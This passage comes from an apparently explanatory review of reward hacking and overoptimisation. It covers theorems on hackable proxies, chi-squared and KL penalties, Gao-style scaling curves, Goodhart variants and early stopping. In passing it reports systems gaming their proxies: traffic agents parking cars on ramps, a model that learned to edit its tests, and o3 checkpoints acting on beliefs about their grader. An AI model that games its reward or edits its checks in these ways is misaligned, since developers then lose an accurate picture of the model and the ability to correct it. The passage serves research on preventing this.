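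| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives no points for the kitchen but is still safe. When it scores one choice of rooms above another, the higher-scoring choice leads by at least one point on the attic and bedroom. The kitchen is worth only one point to the owner, so counting it could at most cancel that lead. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is unsafe because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would rather have the two rooms.

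The same is true when the proxy gives the rooms the wrong weights. Suppose it counts each room as 1, but the kitchen is really worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5. The proxy is still safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy fails, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together. A designer can therefore ignore details as long as, taken together, they matter less than anything the proxy does count, but checking this requires knowing how much the ignored details matter.

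### Why randomness removes the safe cases

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe from hacking only if the robot always makes the same choice. Suppose the robot can also choose at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Another cleans the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten, for a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The proxy is now hackable because it ranks the first policy higher even though that policy's true return is lower.

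Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the visit count, the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that situation, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a) over all situations and actions, so it is linear in the visit counts. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the return for a given reward function rises fastest in the same direction at every point.

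Let u be this direction for the true reward and v the direction for the proxy, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Now move the policy a little way along v − u. The proxy return changes in proportion to

v · (v − u) = 1 − cos θ

and the true return in proportion to

u · (v − u) = −(1 − cos θ).

This step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward except in two cases. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If either reward is trivial, it has no direction and the argument does not apply.

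The argument requires that a policy can be changed slightly in any direction. Policies that randomise allow this because their probabilities can always be shifted slightly. This often remains possible when the set of policies is restricted. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if training only finds policies with close to the best possible proxy score, or policies that choose the same action nearly every time.

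With a finite list of policies, a change that would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward may not lead to any policy on the list. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy then exists for any true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. Along a line, any reward steadily rises, steadily falls or stays flat, so a second reward can only rank the policies in the same order as the first, reverse that order or rate them all equally.

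The same paper extends the analysis to agents that train inside a learned simulation. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing, but these would not have worked in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for this kind of error, but finds no counterpart to the guarantee for finite lists.

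Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from human data are "almost certainly hackable", and that developers should therefore treat them as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then check that policy before using it. They also admit that their definition is "arguably too strict", because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across it. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give a low score to a policy that solved climate change and left the plates dirty, but no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Hackability means that optimising the proxy could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how likely or how serious that is.

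### How bad an omission can get

The earlier paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses how serious the harm can be for one source of the gap, a proxy that leaves out some of what a person cares about. In its model, the person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's proxy includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

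In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than the other two, so the proxy counts only those. Suppose the system begins with little revenue and plenty of diversity and well-being:

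| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together. Past the point where revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being are balanced, the system keeps reducing diversity and well-being for smaller and smaller gains in revenue and engagement, and the true utility ends lower than it began.

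Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score better. In the example, the damage stops at zero, but their main theorem gives conditions under which it has no limit, so that optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level the person names.

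The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better, and always uses up more of the shared resource.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes steadily more expensive.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
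- The machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

These conditions fit a company that trades well-being for clicks. They fit less well when the omitted attribute does not compete with the measured ones, or when something outside the system keeps that attribute from falling very far. The theorem also does not cover training that is stopped early, since it describes only where optimisation ends up.

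One remedy is to keep updating the proxy. In the example, revenue and engagement were the right things to include at first, because a unit of resources put into them added the most utility. They became the wrong choice only after the balanced point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can steadily increase utility by updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Another remedy is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the machine has to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

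Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about fixed objectives that judge only outcomes. They model an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Under their conditions, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply more information about what they want than is practical. An incompetent agent is safer. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over. In their model, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces something valuable.

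### Judging a proxy by a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues object that almost no proxy counts as safe under Skalse's definition, so it cannot separate good proxies from bad ones. They want a definition that excludes absurd proxies. For example, training on the exact opposite of the true reward makes things worse, but nobody would call that hacking a reasonable measure. They also want the definition to set a threshold, so that a merely mediocre result does not count as hacking.

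One definition of reward hacking starts from a reference policy, which might be a typical human driver or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy qualifies under this definition if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

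In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, almost nobody stops on a ramp and stays there, and higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to park the self-driving cars on the entry ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, while the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

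*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition. The definition's threshold does not separate a minor loss from a disaster, so *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a second, much lower reference point, the value of a world that develops with no relation to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly worse than if nobody had switched it on, but still far better than in that world.

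### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Using the new definition, Laidlaw and colleagues prove in only a few steps how much true improvement a given proxy improvement guarantees.

First rescale both rewards so that, under the reference policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the rescaled true reward Z and the rescaled proxy P. Their correlation is ρ. Now consider the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for,

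G = P − ρZ.

Under the reference policy, G has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². Under the new policy, the average of G is the proxy gain minus ρ times the true gain.

Next, ask how far the average of G can move when the policy changes. Let μ₀ be the share of the time that the reference policy spends on each combination of situation and action, and let μ be the same for the new policy. The average moves by

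Σ (μ − μ₀) G = Σ [√μ₀ × G] × [(μ − μ₀) / √μ₀].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the left-hand brackets add up to the variance of G, 1 − ρ². The squares of the right-hand brackets add up to a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the chi-squared divergence, or χ². So

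proxy gain − ρ × true gain ≤ √((1 − ρ²) χ²)

and, rearranged,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the square-root term is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the true reward must have risen by at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8, or 1.0. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when χ² reaches about 11.1. When χ² is 25, the lower bound is −1.25, so the true reward could have fallen substantially despite the same proxy gain.

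The loophole in the two-action example gives a sense of how quickly χ² grows. The model there started by using the loophole in 1 percent of its attempts. With that starting policy as the reference, the two measures of distance compare as follows:

| Loophole's share of attempts | Kullback–Leibler divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 80 |

The Kullback–Leibler penalty that developers normally use grows with the logarithm of how many times more often the model does something, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself. A χ² penalty therefore penalizes a policy much more heavily for making a rare action common. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². In their theorem, the multiple is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

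They also recommend measuring the distance over the situations the policy ends up in, not only over the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, but over time this took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two measurements are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ widely for an agent that takes many steps.

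The guarantee applies only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy would never do, so it doesn't cover a valuable but wholly new strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain can never be above zero. A poorer proxy lowers the largest gain that can be guaranteed, even though the formula divides by ρ. At a χ² of 4, that gain is 1.0 when ρ is 0.8 but only about 0.31 when ρ is 0.3.

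### Testing the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings. Three were traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations from a 2022 study of reward hacking by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The fourth setting was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In the fifth, they trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward.

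The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so a negative number closer to zero is an improvement.

| | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
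| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on it without a penalty left the true reward well below where it started. With the χ² penalty, training raised the true reward above its starting value in every setting.

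The size of the gain varied widely. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the penalised policy achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward brought, but in the epidemic simulation it achieved only 11 percent. A likely reason is that the epidemic proxy omits political cost, and a penalty can keep a policy near familiar behaviour but cannot supply information missing from the reward. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over the usual penalty was 0.13, smaller than the variation between runs with the usual penalty. The chatbot's "true" reward was also imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that a model could hack it too.

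The figures also show each method at its best setting, which the researchers needed the true reward to identify. Developers use a proxy because they lack the true reward, so they could not find the best setting this way.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take up this weakness in work from April 2026. Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Their method finds the one under which the current policy does worst, trains the policy to do better on it, and repeats. There is a formula for the worst case, so the method does not have to search for it. With both rewards rescaled as before, it yields a sharper guarantee:

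true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For a ρ of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, the new formula guarantees a true gain of 1.6 instead of 1.0. This advantage shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Both guarantees reach zero at a χ² of about 11.1, so the new formula doesn't extend the range in which a true gain is guaranteed.

In the same five settings, Liu and colleagues' policies did better than the earlier method's under the worst-case reward and about as well under the true one. Part of the improvement came from longer training of the second neural network that both methods use to estimate how unusual each action is. The earlier work had trained this network too little, so its policies still entered situations that the reference policy never visited, where the guarantee does not apply. Training the network for longer made the earlier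 method more robust as well.

Liu and colleagues also developed a version for cases where developers can list the features that matter but don't know how to weight them. It identifies the weights under which the policy would perform worst, which shows developers where the proxy most needs fixing. It handles wrong weights better than missing features, since its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature that wasn't on the list.

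Both methods require a value for ρ, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. Developers could instead estimate ρ by having people carefully judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and comparing those judgements with the proxy. The estimate would be only as good as the judgements, so it would miss any problem the judges overlooked.

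## What happens to the intended outcome as the score is pushed higher

A proxy that tracks the true reward under the reference policy can stop tracking it once training has moved the policy far from that reference. Researchers who measured this usually found that the two rewards rise together at first, then the true reward levels off and falls while the proxy keeps rising. Continuing to optimise the proxy after the true reward has peaked is called overoptimisation.

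### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The horizontal axis of this curve is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and the reference policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and the logarithm is natural. The KL is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become, averaged over the responses the new policy writes. If every response the new policy writes is ten times as likely as before, the KL is 2.3.

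The simplest way to optimise a proxy involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the grader picks the one with the highest score. Here the KL has an exact formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and call a response's position u. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of n has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n responses, log u averages −1/n, so

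KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 10 responses gives a KL of 1.4, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives a KL of 5.9. The number of responses needed grows exponentially with KL.

### A reward model in place of people

Most later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

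One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses to choose from | Answer the proxy picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single prompts are uneven like this, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores can be wrong too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but it doesn't measure any additional gap between the gold model and what people want.

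### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues set the gold reward R to zero for the initial policy and wrote d for √KL. Two formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier fall. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name.

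The gold reward peaks where its slope reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). The gain is entirely lost at twice that d, which is four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β times that d. The gain is entirely lost at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

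With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| n | KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so a moderate overshoot lowers the gold score only slightly. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

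Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing how far the two methods have optimized. A policy can change a great deal without affecting its score, and all of that change adds to the KL. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In their set-up, a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early.

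### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models withstood more optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly as the reward model grew, but for reinforcement learning, β fell while α stayed about the same.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

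The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected, though they compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters performed better at the start than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the value of refreshing the reward model. Suppose developers divide training into k equal rounds, and before each round they collect new judgements on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

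k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The gain is the last term, which grows more and more slowly as k increases. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with much smaller models. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, and the best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. For most variants, the improvements diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

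### Four Goodhart effects

The formulas describe the curve but don't explain it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

The *regressional* effect occurs because choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, both follow normal distributions, and both average zero, then

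expected true reward = proxy reward × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Developers who know the variances can correct their estimate, but halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the grader still picks the same response.

Under this formula the true reward always rises with the proxy. The regressional effect can therefore make progress disappointing but cannot produce the fall.

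The *extremal* effect can make the intended outcome worse as the score rises. Optimisation pushes the system into unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. In language models, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their curves to this effect, and they interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as a sign of greater robustness. The circling boat is another example, because the link between score and racing broke down in the lagoon.

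The *causal* effect arises when someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. An intervention can also change the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they change the wind in the area.

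The *adversarial* effect involves another agent with its own goals. In a popular story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that are. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, as the later o3 checkpoints did, is closer to manipulating a proxy deliberately.

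### Errors with heavy tails

The regressional formula assumes normally distributed errors, under which huge errors almost never occur. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the chance of one exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL offers no protection when errors are heavy-tailed.

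In a numerical example of their argument, a policy behaves just like the reference policy, except that one response in every t gets a score at least t too high. The average proxy reward rises by at least 1, while the true reward hardly changes. The KL depends on how rare such errors were under the reference policy. The table compares a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability 1/t², to a normal error with standard deviation 1.

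| Size of the error, t | Share of responses with it | KL, heavy-tailed error | KL, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 500 |

A more extreme exploit needs a larger KL divergence when errors are normally distributed, but a smaller one when they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, even a very strict KL limit therefore allows a policy with an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement. The χ² distance in this example would stay close to 1 rather than shrink.

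Kwa and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In that case, if the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty lets the true reward rise without limit. This conflicts with the falling curves in the gold-model experiments, probably because a reward model's errors are not independent of quality. They are concentrated in unfamiliar responses, and optimisation pushes the model towards those responses.

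*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails make the strong form more likely.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that they looked mostly light-tailed. They plotted the scores each model gave to tens of thousands of texts and searched for text that the larger model would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy using it in 1 percent of responses would have a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but a different source of reward could have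 heavier tails. Capping the reward would remove the danger however heavy the tails are.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

Policy size made little difference to where the gold reward peaked, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) that capability can matter a great deal. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations described earlier and the Atari game Riverraid, then trained agents whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

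Agents trained on five of the nine proxies ended up with a low true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew, because the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic simulation, smaller networks slowed the traffic slightly to let cars merge from the entry ramp, and only the larger ones learned to park those cars on the ramp.

Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, training for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

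One of the four harmless proxies rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. More capable agents therefore come closer to the proxy's best policy, which sometimes also does well on the true reward.

Sudden drops are a problem for anyone who relies on a smooth formula, because the drops can't be predicted from the results of smaller agents. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because although it fell during training, it was still clearly positive in most cases. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they report performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one task.

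### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model, which might seem to leave nothing to overoptimise. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the standard objective, average reward minus β times the KL. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

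r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

Any policy therefore implies a reward. DPO takes pairs of responses that people have compared and adjusts the policy until the preferred response in each pair has the higher implied reward. The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. For all three methods, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse.

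The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence of a rise followed by a fall than of the curve's exact shape. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Overoptimisation persisted after correcting for the length of the summaries.

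Rafailov and colleagues attribute the worsening outcome to how little the training objective constrains the model. The loss compares only the two responses in each pair, so it can keep improving while the model shifts probability to responses that nobody has judged.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The early rise has held up, and it now has an explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They show that a policy with a KL of K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The value of t that makes this limit tightest is √(2K)/σ, which gives

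gain ≤ σ√(2K).

This explains why √KL is the natural scale. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data doesn't help choose among the rest. The largest of 2M normal values is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average, so the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of KL or log M, whichever is smaller. Developers should therefore let the KL grow in line with log M. Returns on data diminish quickly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41 percent.

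Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root law accounted for about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but do not distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy. The theory explains why the true reward rises and levels off, but not why it then falls, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and with such a proxy the true reward never declines.

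Wang and colleagues call the eventual fall "a structural guarantee" when training optimises a compressed version of what people want. The evidence is weaker, since several of the flawed proxies above never produced a fall. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that under best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward either moves steadily in one direction, which can mean steady improvement, or turns exactly once. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. For example, if a response at position u on the proxy's scale has a true reward of u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, the average under best-of-n rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 near n = 50 and then climbs towards 0.5. It is safe to assume at most one turn in the average only if the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the proxy's scale.

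In practice, the intended outcome repeatedly improves and then worsens as the score is pushed higher. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for ordinary best-of-n on language models, and finds that subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses from the score lets quality keep improving as n grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that control robots, where the selected actions increasingly had overestimated scores as the number of candidates grew. Choosing at random with a bias towards high scores helped only modestly compared with always taking the top-scoring action.

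Many graders are now language models that compare two responses in writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold model on short stories, then used them to train story-writing policies. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the gold model. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 rating points compared with 60 for the other policies. A grader's accuracy on existing responses is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will work when a policy is optimised against it.

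Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, which agrees with the 2022 result for reward models. The results agree less well with the 2022 finding on policy size. Under reasoning judges, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. These peaks are measured in training steps, not KL, so the larger policies may have just moved away from their starting point faster.

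The ratings also depend on the gold model, which answers at once and may favour judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from a policy trained by a quick judge in only 42. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained by the quick judge began with the same line.

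## How the metric decides whether training stops or continues

If the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy keeps climbing, developers should stop training near the true reward's peak. They can't see the true reward, so they use a selection measure to choose between checkpoints and decide when to stop. This works well when the measure gets worse as the intended outcome does, but if it shares the proxy's faults, developers train past the peak and keep the wrong checkpoint.

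### Early stopping, step by step

Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the score on a finite sample, and the goal is to do well on all the data the sample represents.

A typical version has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside examples that the updates will never use.
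2. At regular intervals, save a checkpoint and score it on these held-out examples.
3. If the score is the best so far, reset a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. Stop when the counter reaches a chosen limit, called the patience.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score, which is usually not the last one.

Here is an invented run with a patience of 3, where a lower loss is better:

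| Pass through the data | Training loss | Held-out loss | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 3 |

The training loss falls throughout the run, so it gives the developers no reason to stop. The held-out loss is lowest after the fourth pass and has not improved on that by the seventh, so they end the run there and go back to the fourth checkpoint.

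Held-out scores are noisy, so a patience of 1 would often end a run because of a single unlucky check. Too much patience wastes computing time but does little other harm if the developers return to the best checkpoint. Low patience can also end a run on a plateau. In the earlier example, where a model slowly learned to edit its tests, the average reward hardly moved for most of the run. A rule that required a noticeable gain would probably have stopped training during that period and avoided the loophole by luck. The same rule would also miss a useful skill that took as long to emerge.

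Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high. This is a good reason to report results on a third set of examples, as the pneumonia researchers did.

### When the stopping rule watches the proxy

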